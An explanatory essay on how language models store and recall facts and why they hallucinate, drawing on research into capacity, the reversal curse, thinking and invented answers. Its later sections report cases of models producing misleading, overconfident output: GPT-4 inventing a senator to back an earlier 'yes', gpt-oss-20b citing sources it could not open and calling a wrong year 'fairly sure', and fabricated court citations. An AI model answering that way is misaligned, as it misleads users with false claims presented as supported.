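How much a model can store is easier to measure than where it stores it. The usual unit is the bit, the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. A fact with D equally likely values carries log₂ D bits. If a model gives the right value a probability of p, it still lacks −log₂ p bits, so the amount it has stored is

bits stored = log₂ D + log₂ p

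A university chosen at random from 300 carries 8.2 bits of information. A model that gives the right university a probability of 1/300 has stored none of them, since that is no better than chance. A model that gives it a probability of one half has stored 7.2 bits, and a model that gives it a probability of 1 has stored all 8.2.

Allen-Zhu and Li applied this method to invented biographies similar to those Zucchet and colleagues later used. Each person's gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer together contain 47.6 bits. Names count too, because the model has to learn which of the possible names appear in the data. With a million people and 160 million possible names, this adds log₂ 160, or 7.3 bits per person. A model's capacity in bits per parameter is the total number of bits it has stored, not counting the sentences around the facts, divided by its number of parameters.

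The team trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about up to 10 million people. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, the most any model stored was about 1 bit per parameter. The shape of the network made little difference to capacity. Rounding a trained model's parameters from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced its capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

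Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, found the same limit of about 2 bits per parameter in models of 1 million to 40 million parameters. They also ran each model's layers four times on every input, which gave it more computation with the same parameters. This made the models better at combining facts but did not let them store more.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation in *How much do language models memorize?* by training models on random tokens instead of text. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits and no part of it helped to predict the rest. If a model gives a whole sequence a probability of p, software can use the model to compress the sequence to about −log₂ p bits. The difference between 704 bits and the compressed size is the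 amount the model has memorised.

As the team enlarged the training set, the total stored rose until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage. The gap between 3.6 and 2 bits is probably due to the tasks. A model trained on random sequences only has to memorise their content, while one trained on biographies also has to learn the sentence templates and connect each value with a name in any wording.

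When Morris and colleagues switched to real text from web pages, models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With still more text, they memorised less of each passage and relied more on patterns that many passages share. Large models train on far more text than they can memorise. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of that. Text can't be compressed nearly that much, so the model could not have memorised all of it.

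### How many birthdays would fit

A birthday without the year carries log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. A model with a trillion parameters that stores 2 bits in each could therefore hold

(1,000,000,000,000 × 2) / 8.5 ≈ 235 billion birthdays

which is more than 25 times the number of people alive.

The real number is much smaller, partly because the model also has to store whose birthday each one is. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data with a million people, a name takes up nearly as much space as a birthday. The parameters must also hold grammar, vocabulary and skills such as reasoning and following instructions, which Li treats as competing with facts for the same space. Nobody has measured how a large model divides its parameters between these uses.

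The number of exposures matters even more. To reach 2 bits per parameter, the training text would have to include each birthday about 1,000 times. If stating a birthday takes ten tokens, 235 billion birthdays would need about 2,350 trillion tokens of training text, while the 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

Training on other text can also reduce the number of facts a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with "junk" text, using seven junk tokens for every useful one. At 100 exposures per fact, capacity for the useful facts fell to a twentieth of what it had been without the junk. At 300 exposures it fell to a third, and at 1,000 the loss was small. Adding a special token at the start of every useful passage, much as a web address might identify Wikipedia, reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one, apparently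 because the models learned by themselves which text was worth memorising.

Even if capacity fell twentyfold from 1 bit per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would have room for about 6 billion birthdays. The GPTKB project drew 38.4 million triples from GPT-5.1. At 50 bits each, which is more than most simple facts carry, they come to 1.9 billion bits, or the capacity of a model with about a billion parameters. GPT-5.1 certainly stores more than those triples, but ordinary facts would still fill only a small part of a very large model's capacity.

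Capacity is therefore a real limit for small models, but it probably isn't why a trillion-parameter model doesn't know a particular person's birthday. More likely, the training text mentioned the date too rarely or never. This conclusion extrapolates from models of at most half a billion parameters to one 2,000 times larger, and a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues points the other way. They calculated that memorising all of Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters, but they based this on models that had seen each fact 50 to 200 times, and their own results show that recall keeps improving up to about 1,000 exposures. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because a model needs many more parameters to store a fact that it sees rarely.

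### Can capacity grow faster than the number of parameters?

If every parameter holds about 2 bits, a model needs twice as many parameters to store twice as many facts. *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) challenges this rule. The team generated random triples in which each subject, relation and object was a single token, and looked for the smallest model that could memorise all of them without an error. The models had one attention layer and one feed-forward layer, and the team measured model size by width, the number of entries in each token's vector.

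The required width grew very slowly. For 45 facts it was about 3, and for 49,920 facts it was 19. If N is the number of facts and d the smallest sufficient width, the best fit was

d = 2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

The number of facts that a model can memorise grows exponentially with its width. The number of parameters in the two layers grows only with the square of the width, so on this measure a larger model stores far more facts per parameter. Basareh and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier studies to better training. They trained their models on each fact up to 40,000 times and searched extensively for the best training settings. When they tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, as in earlier studies, the advantage disappeared.

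Most of the disagreement, however, is about which parameters to count. The largest model had 4,617 parameters in its layers, and each would have to hold about 152 bits to account for all the facts, which is impossible for a 32-bit number. The rest of the information must be in the embedding table, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each subject in these experiments had its own token, so the table grew with the number of facts, and in the largest model it made up 99% of all parameters. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, capacity levelled off at 2.0 to 2.2 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

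Another of their experiments shows how much the required width depends on the table. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but used fewer subjects and more relations, which shrank the vocabulary to 1/48 of its original size. The required width then rose from 6 to 45. Counting all parameters, the models store about 2.2 bits per parameter with the large vocabulary and 1.8 with the small one.

A chatbot's vocabulary is fixed before training, regardless of how many people the model has to know about. Most names are several tokens long, so the model has to combine those tokens and store facts about the person in its other layers. Pretraining on web text also differs from these experiments in how often the model sees each fact. Basareh and colleagues trained on every fact at every step, because random batches caused setbacks that required larger models. In a web corpus, a little-known person's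 birthday may appear once or twice among trillions of tokens. Basareh and colleagues leave open whether the logarithmic relation holds beyond 50,000 facts, or for facts written in ordinary language.

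## How a stored fact is recalled, and why recall fails

A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. A model has *encoded* a fact if it completes the fact correctly in a context like the one it learned it from. It can *recall* the fact if it answers questions about it correctly, however they are worded. For facts that Wikipedia covers, the best models now fail at recall far more often than at encoding.

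### From the subject's name to the answer

A model should complete the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises the usual account of how it does so. Early attention layers gather the tokens of the subject's name into the vector at its last token, "Music". Feed-forward layers then add many facts about the subject to that vector. Later attention layers pick out the fact needed to complete the prompt and carry it to the prompt's last token, "by", from which the model computes the next word.

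Much of the evidence comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. Only attention moves information between tokens, so they blocked it in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation ("is owned by"), lowered it by 35–45%, in earlier layers. The last token therefore receives the relation first and the information about the subject later.

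The team converted the subject's vector into word scores, as the model does with its final vector, to see what it contained by then. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. Across many subjects, nearly half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off the early feed-forward layers at that token cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

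For the last step, Geva and colleagues looked at what each attention layer added to the last token. In 68% of the prompts, the answer was the top-scoring word in at least one of these additions. The same word ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention had selected it from many candidates. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the parameters of a single attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) already linked the subject to the answer. Attention layers apparently store some facts as well as move them.

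The order of these steps is well supported for the two models because the evidence comes from interventions. The last step is less certain. The team found no such selection by attention in about a third of the prompts, and reading a vector as words is only an approximation. The type of layer involved also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that recall depends mainly on early feed-forward layers in GPT models and Llama 3.1 8B, but on early attention layers in Llama 3.2 3B and most Qwen models.

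Hochman and colleagues studied how facts get into the subject's vector in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In one example, they used the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", froze the vector for Merkel's name after a given layer, and checked whether the model still answered "German". It did from layer 9 onward. They then searched for earlier layers that the model could skip, replacing the skipped layers' values with those from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. Most facts needed several layers, often with unneeded ones in between. Most also had at least one alternative set of layers that worked, usually deeper in the network.

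This may explain why causal tracing predicts so poorly where an edit will work. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds if it changes any necessary step in the computation, even if the fact is stored elsewhere.

The vector at the end of a question also has to represent what the question asks for. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this request from the answer. They asked Qwen 2.5 3B which continent Kenya is in, and asked the same about China. They took the difference between the two vectors, removed the part that represented the continents, and used the remainder to push the Kenya vector toward China. Doing this in layers where the answer was still forming changed both the answer and the continent information in later layers. In a related test on three models, the answer depended less on the request and more on the retrieved content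 in later layers, though Llama had no sustained range of layers in which changing the request had an effect.

Recall can also produce candidate answers unrelated to the subject. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes attention heads that respond mostly to the relation and promote many answers that fit it, whatever the subject. With "is owned by", such heads would promote the names of companies. If the model then gets little information from the subject's name, a company could still be its top answer. Preliminary results suggest that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

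### The reversal curse

In all these prompts, the model is given the subject and has to supply an attribute. It often does much worse when given the attribute and asked for the subject. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed to name Cruise when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a correct parent 79% of the time. When they asked for the child of each parent it had identified, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts was enough.

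A model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to answer when asked who or what is B. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "A is B" is only shorthand. For example, the reverse of "is the mother of" is "is the child of". A test is fair only if the original fact implies the reversed one.

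The celebrity test does not establish the cause, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained, and post-training may have made it less likely to identify private people. Berglund and colleagues therefore trained models on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name first. The largest GPT-3 model then answered 50% of questions that gave the name and 0% of those that gave the description. On other facts that always put the description first, it scored 97% when questions followed the trained order and 0.1% when they reversed it. In reversed questions, it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name. Using larger models or training on more of these facts did not help. Models can, however, reverse a statement that is in the prompt.

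Reversal failures likely occur because training on "A is B" teaches a model to predict B after A, but not A after B. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested whether models instead misunderstand inverse relations and found that they do not, since accuracy was nearly the same in both directions after training on facts in both orders.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested training that hides parts of a sentence and has the model fill them in. This raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 4B on reversed questions about the invented celebrities from near zero to 45%. Accuracy fell back to 0% when the training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for. Even in successful models, the internal vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier could not tell such a pair from a pair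 of unrelated facts. These models had apparently stored the two directions as separate facts, although the tests would miss a more complicated link between them.

More training text reduces the reversal curse only for facts that come up often. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) notes that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts appear rarely. A rare fact may never appear in the opposite order. The paper's remedy is to train on each text a second time with the words reversed but names kept intact, which greatly improved performance on questions that ask for a fact in the opposite order.

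### WikiProfile

A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether a model lacks the fact or can't recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a test called WikiProfile to distinguish these cases. It has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten questions about each fact. Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the facts and wrote the questions, and a search-based check removed questions with more than one possible answer. People then reviewed the facts that were hardest for the strongest models and discarded 43 of them.

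One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

| Type of question | What the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The article's opening, cut off after "along with bassist" | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | The same opening, followed by a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
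| Direct, in two wordings | Only a question about who the bassist was | Bobby Paterson |
| Reversed, in two wordings | Only a question about which band Paterson and the others formed | Love and Money |
| Multiple choice, four versions | Each direct or reversed question with four options | As above |

Calderon and colleagues put every question to 13 models eight times with *thinking* (intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer) and eight times without. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed at least one of the first two questions in the table without thinking. It counted as known only if the model passed all four direct and reversed questions that had no multiple-choice options.

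GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% without thinking and 11–12% with it. Small models more often lacked the fact. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. As these models grew, however, the share of facts they encoded but could not recall rose to as much as 40% without thinking.

Rare facts were harder mainly at the recall stage. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-read and least-read fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

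Reversed questions were also harder for almost every model. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question was direct and 74% when it was reversed. But when models chose from four options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions and fail only at producing the answer.

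That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Multiple choice lets a model with only the forward link start from each option and check it against the question, which turns a reversed question back into a direct one. Some options are also easy to rule out. For example, the reversed question about Love and Money mentions three former members of Friends Again, and Friends Again is one of the four options. The result is therefore compatible with the two directions being separate facts, as Coda-Forno and colleagues propose.

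### Was the fact really encoded?

Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the scoring, which counts a fact as encoded if the model passes one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four. Some of the gap would remain under a more even standard, since GPT-5 failed to recall about 17% of its encoded facts even when Calderon and colleagues counted only the direct questions.

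The context in the encoding questions may also help a model guess. Its median length is 100 words, and it can include the place, the period and several related names, which narrow down the possible answers. Calderon and colleagues excluded answers that seemed guessable, and the context never contains the answer. The smallest Gemma model failed on most of the facts despite receiving the same context, so they can't be easy to guess. But a larger model knows more about the surrounding subject and can make better guesses, so some of the 95–98% may be facts that it inferred from the context, though nobody has measured how many.

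Models are also more likely to have encoded facts from Wikipedia than most other facts, because developers probably include Wikipedia in almost every training corpus and other websites copy and paraphrase it. Even the "rare" facts in WikiProfile come from the opening paragraph of an encyclopedia article. In Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, the best models miss most of the rarest facts. Li did not test encoding separately, so the models may have stored some of those facts but failed to recall them. Still, the evidence on forgetting suggests that a model retains very little of a fact it sees only once or twice. Models probably miss encyclopedia facts mainly because recall fails, and much rarer facts mainly because they are not stored. The available tests don't show how rare a fact must be before missing storage becomes the main cause.

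### Asking again in other words

Kim and colleagues use a different test, which gives the model no extra context. If the model answers a question wrongly, they ask it again with other wordings, instructions and sampling settings. They treat the fact as accessible if any attempt produces the right answer, and as absent or unreachable if none does.

They call a wrong answer of the accessible sort a *semantic illusion*. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the ark was Noah's. If no attempt succeeds and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a *confabulation*, the clinical word for false memories that people produce without intending to deceive. They label the rest "expressed uncertainty".

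| Label | Share when the model must answer | Share when it may reply "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

In these two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, most wrong answers concerned facts that the model could state correctly when the question was worded differently. Letting the models say they didn't know mainly affected the confabulations. This is partly due to the definitions, because an error counts as a semantic illusion if the model gives even one right answer, however often it says it doesn't know.

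About ten rewordings give fairly stable labels, but an eleventh might succeed where ten failed, so Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on the share of facts that the model can't reach. Testers can also credit a model with a fact it doesn't know. For a typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of 30 rewordings correctly, and Llama 13%. The rewordings contained no hints, but a model will sometimes guess correctly if a question has only a few plausible answers.

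The labels predict which errors are easier to fix. Kim and colleagues tested seven methods that use signs of a model's uncertainty to find and correct wrong answers. Of the errors these methods flagged, they corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions but only 2–4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside information did better on confabulations but still corrected only about 20% of them. This improvement is consistent with many confabulations being about facts that the model lacks.

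Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in any of 104 comparisons with WikiProfile, which seems to contradict this test. But they compared success rates over all the facts, and a model can get different facts right with each wording and still have the same overall score. Kim and colleagues looked for any success on a single question, which shows such differences.

### How thinking helps recall

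Thinking before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts in WikiProfile that models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded but could not recall directly. It recovered at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20 percentage points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

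It is less obvious why thinking should help with a question that needs no reasoning, such as who plays bass in a band. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall*, using models that can answer with thinking on or off. When Qwen3-32B attempted each SimpleQA question repeatedly, thinking nearly doubled the share it answered correctly at least once. Thinking did not help more with questions that required several steps than with simple ones.

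Thinking before answering can improve recall partly because it adds computation, since the model runs again for each token it generates. Researchers tested this by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, another set of factual questions. A single "Let me think." helped less. On SimpleQA, the benefit grew until the filler was about 2,000 tokens long and then declined.

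Filler never helped as much as real thinking, and the content of the thinking explains much of the difference. With thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly named "Jitari Malla" as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then turned thinking off and added the facts from this list to the prompt, except the one that gave the answer. The model again answered correctly, but with filler of the same length it named the seventh king. The researchers call this effect factual priming. Related facts bring the model closer to the context in which it learned the answer, much as the opening of a Wikipedia article does in WikiProfile.

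### How thinking leads to invented answers

The facts a model lists while thinking come from the same parameters as its answers, so they can be false too. Gekhman and colleagues checked them against web search results. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of final answers were right when all listed facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

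Hard questions probably lead to more errors in both the thinking and the answer, which alone would produce much of this gap. Among attempts at the same question, those that listed false facts were still right less often, but the difference seems to have been much smaller. Using only attempts whose listed facts were all true would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA from 27.9% to 31.3%, a modest gain for a procedure that requires checking every fact.

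Longer thinking can also make a model answer when it would otherwise have declined. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) varied how long 14 models thought about factual questions. Most of the models were told to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". More thinking did not consistently improve accuracy for most models, and several gave more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered about 25 percentage points more of the questions wrongly when it thought longer, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with more thinking, but in 93% of the cases where an error disappeared, it had declined to answer instead.

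These results are compatible with the gains from thinking in the other two studies, because Calderon, Gekhman and their colleagues compared thinking with no thinking, while Zhao and colleagues mostly compared short thinking with long. Zhao and colleagues also found that some thinking can be better than none. They argue that the benefit is limited because thinking can make a stored fact easier to reach but can't supply one that is in neither the prompt nor the model's parameters.

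The text a model writes while thinking can still make a guess look better supported. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which gpt-oss-20b was asked when a researcher received recognition from the AI association AAAI. With little thinking, it listed a few possibilities and declined to answer. With more thinking, it suggested "maybe in 2005", referred to the researcher's CV and a list on the association's website, neither of which it could open, and wrote that it was "fairly sure" of the year. It then answered 2005, which was wrong.

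## What a made-up answer consists of

When a model lacks a fact or can't recall it, the software still has to select a next token. The formula that turns the candidate tokens' scores into probabilities always makes the probabilities add up to one. If no candidate has a high score, the formula spreads the probability over many weak ones. It has no result that means "not found", unlike a database search, which can return nothing.

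A model can end its reply at once or write "I don't know", but the software has to select those tokens like any others. Kalai and colleagues treat "I don't know" as one possible response alongside the right and wrong answers. Suppose a user asks a model for a birthday, and the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 10% and divides the rest evenly among the 365 dates. Each date then has a probability of about 0.25%, so "I don't know" is about 40 times as likely as any single date. If the software draws a reply at random according to these probabilities, it still produces a date nine times out of ten.

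### What narrows the candidates

A model that doesn't know a birthday will still answer with a date rather than a city. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, measured how widely the probability was spread at each token of a model's answers. The next token was nearly certain at most steps, and the spread widened at only a few. In one answer, the model settled on Britain early and on the name Nicola later, and the words in between were highly predictable. A made-up sentence therefore consists mostly of words that the model predicts well, with guesses at a few points.

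The right answer can be the most probable one overall, but a model may still output a wrong one because the right answer's probability is split among several first tokens. In one example, the answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, which has several accepted names. The tokens that could begin the right answer had a total probability of 0.50, including 0.24 for "Saint", 0.13 for "C" and 0.12 for "St". But "Mos", presumably the start of "Moscow", had 0.31, so software that always takes the most probable token would select it.

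Across nine models, tokens that could begin the right answer had a combined probability of at least 20% in 16–47% of the wrong answers. Yeom and colleagues conclude that the models often had the right answer available. Their measure probably overstates how often, because if the model writes "Adam Levine" when the right answer is Adam Smith, the probability of "Adam" counts towards the right answer. About 80% of the cases are like this. Cases like Saint Basil's, where the model started on a different answer, made up only 3–10% of all wrong answers.

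It is less clear why a model gives one wrong answer rather than another. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) suggests that a model which doesn't know who directed a film may name a better-known director. In its tests, about 40–70% of the wrongly named entities were more popular than the right ones. This is weak evidence that models tend to pick famous names, because a name picked at random from the same pool would be more popular than the right one about half the time. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found the opposite when it had models choose between two scientists. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of all the questions, but in only 45–57% of the questions that models got wrong. Models may know enough about famous scientists to rule them out, though here the question supplied both names, so the models did not have to think of one.

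The subject's fame also affects the kind of error. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), wrong answers strongly associated with the subject arise mainly when the subject is popular. The model has few associations for an obscure subject, so it probably falls back on what is typical of subjects of that kind.

### Three answers about one dissertation

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. None of the models searched the web. The first row below comes from the dissertation itself, *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning* (2001).

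| | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissertation | Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT | 2007 |

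ChatGPT came closest, with the right university and a year that was off by one. "Online Algorithms" is nearly right too, because the dissertation analyses three "on-line" problems, in which data arrive piece by piece. They concern an investment strategy, a way of estimating a learning system's error, and search trees that adapt to use. "Other Topics" also fits, because the three problems may seem unrelated, according to the abstract. But none of them is about boosting, a technique for combining weak predictors into a strong one.

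DeepSeek's title follows the same pattern as the real one, "Methods in Machine Learning", but with the wrong adjectives. Its answer also gives the wrong university, Harvard, though Kalai did earn his bachelor's degree there, according to MIT's *Biographical Sketch*. The same page describes Kalai as a postdoctoral fellow at MIT, the university in Llama's answer, and mentions an interest in game theory, which fits Llama's "Playing Games". Llama's answer is right only about the general field.

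Every invented detail is the right type for its place in the answer. Boosting is a real topic in machine learning, Harvard and MIT both award doctorates, and the years are all plausible for a researcher of Kalai's generation. The question mentioned neither machine learning nor algorithms, so the models' parameters must have linked Kalai's name to the field. The universities are weaker evidence, because a model with no information about Kalai could easily guess Harvard or MIT for an American computer scientist.

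Web records also disagree about this dissertation's title. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's page *Adam O. S. Kalai* lists it as "Better Computers for Better People". A Microsoft page for Kalai's *Better Computers for Better People* (2001) has the same abstract and report number as the dissertation. A model could have learned that title from the web, but none of the three models gave it.

### When a common fact displaces a rare one

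A model can also answer wrongly because a more common fact outweighs part of the question. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a model that, when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, named Kim Jong Un. The link between the country and its leader was so strong that the word "singer" had too little effect. They call this *knowledge overshadowing*.

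One kind of made-up answer occurs when the training text contains two groups of statements that share most of their words, and one group is much larger. For example, "Happy New Year" is much more common than "Happy Groundhog Day", so a model that gives too little weight to "Groundhog" will complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year".

To test this, the team trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of random tokens. None of the statements contradicted another, so bad training data could not explain the errors. The larger group had between 2 and 100 times as many statements as the smaller one. Let P be this ratio. Let R be the probability of the common ending after the rare phrase, divided by its probability after the common phrase. The results fit

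R = α × log(P/P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants, so every tenfold increase in P adds the same amount to R. Overshadowing also increased when the distinguishing part was short compared with the shared part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" separates the question from many others about the country.

Larger models showed more overshadowing, which seems to conflict with Li's finding that larger models answer more questions about rare facts. But R covers only statements built to be confused with each other, and the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that larger models make more mistakes overall.

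The team also compared a model's predictions with and without the distinguishing words, then amplified the difference. This improved results on their own overshadowing test by 27.9% with no further training, so in at least some cases the model already held the rarer fact.

### How one error leads to another

An early mistake becomes part of the text that the model has to continue. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with GPT-4 and an early version of ChatGPT in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. In one set of questions, they asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the right answer was always no.

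Across this and two other sets of questions, GPT-4 began 96% of its replies with "Yes" or "No". When asked whether any senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, it said yes and then had to name one to stay consistent. It named John P. Hale, but in a separate conversation it correctly said that Hale had attended Bowdoin College. When the researchers asked about the false supporting claims separately, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own and ChatGPT rejected 67%. So the models produced most of these claims to fit an answer they had already given, not because they lacked the knowledge.

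The models answered all the senator questions correctly when the researchers told them to think step by step. Current models that think before answering should make this mistake less often. But the problem also extends beyond yes-or-no questions, because a long answer contains many claims, and later claims can build on earlier ones.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long answers by Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In an 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Chakrabarti concludes that mistakes snowball faster in larger models. The larger model was still more accurate in both situations, and the ratio was higher because its accuracy improved more after true claims than after false ones. The chance of a false claim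 after a true one fell from 74% to 29%, which implies that the chance after a false one fell from about 80% to 50%.

False claims could also cluster because some parts of a subject are harder than others. Chakrabarti repeated the comparison using only answers that contained both true and false claims, but parts of the same answer can still differ in difficulty. Chakrabarti got better evidence by using a stronger model's predictions to adjust the probabilities after a first false claim, which reduced the share of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74%. Some of that reduction may come from the stronger model's knowledge, although the method was designed to keep the average gap between the two models' predictions the same.

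### Questions about things that don't exist

The user's question is part of the text too, so a false assumption in it can have the same effect as a model's own mistake. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes both to associations the model has learned between pieces of text. A mention of *The Lion King*, for instance, makes "Elton John" a more likely answer.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, tested this with 62,411 invented terms and names. They recombined parts of real ones to make examples such as "myelopathy carcinomas" and "Dock Hill miners' strike", and discarded any that appeared in a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens. They then either asked models whether the thing exists or asked a question that assumes it does. The table shows how often three models neither declined to answer nor expressed doubt when asked about invented terms.

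| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 3% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash usually identified invented terms as fake when asked whether they were real, but it often supplied a meaning when asked for one. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about meaning leaves more room for plausible answers than one about a date. The invented terms also consist of real words or parts of words, from which a model can assemble a definition. Qwen3 8B did much better, but it declined to answer relatively often when asked about real things.

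A web search suggested that 4.6% of the supposedly invented concepts in the test exist, but removing them did not change the findings. The results also seem relevant to real subjects. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and data, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented things correlated strongly with the rate for rare real things (0.78) and only weakly with the rate for common ones (0.31).

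One of the invented events was the "Delta Air train crash". When asked where it happened, Gemma 3 12B called it the "North Tarrytown train disaster" and placed it in North Tarrytown, New York. Mistral 7B said the crash was not widely known, but then described a collision involving a shuttle train at Los Angeles airport and gave an exact date in 2017. Jung and Gonen checked 64 replies that had declined to answer and found that 17% of them still contained false information.

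Models differ greatly in how readily they accept a false premise. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) asked the on-device language model that Apple provides to app developers 110 questions with false premises. It gave confident made-up answers to 69% of them, compared with 7–26% for three other models of similar size.

### Invented court cases

A reference to a court case has a fixed form, with the names of the parties, a court, a year and a page number. A model that has learned the form can fill it in for a case that never happened. A lawyer had used ChatGPT in the first prominent example in the United States, *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in June 2023. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, records ten instances of fabricated case law in *Mata*.

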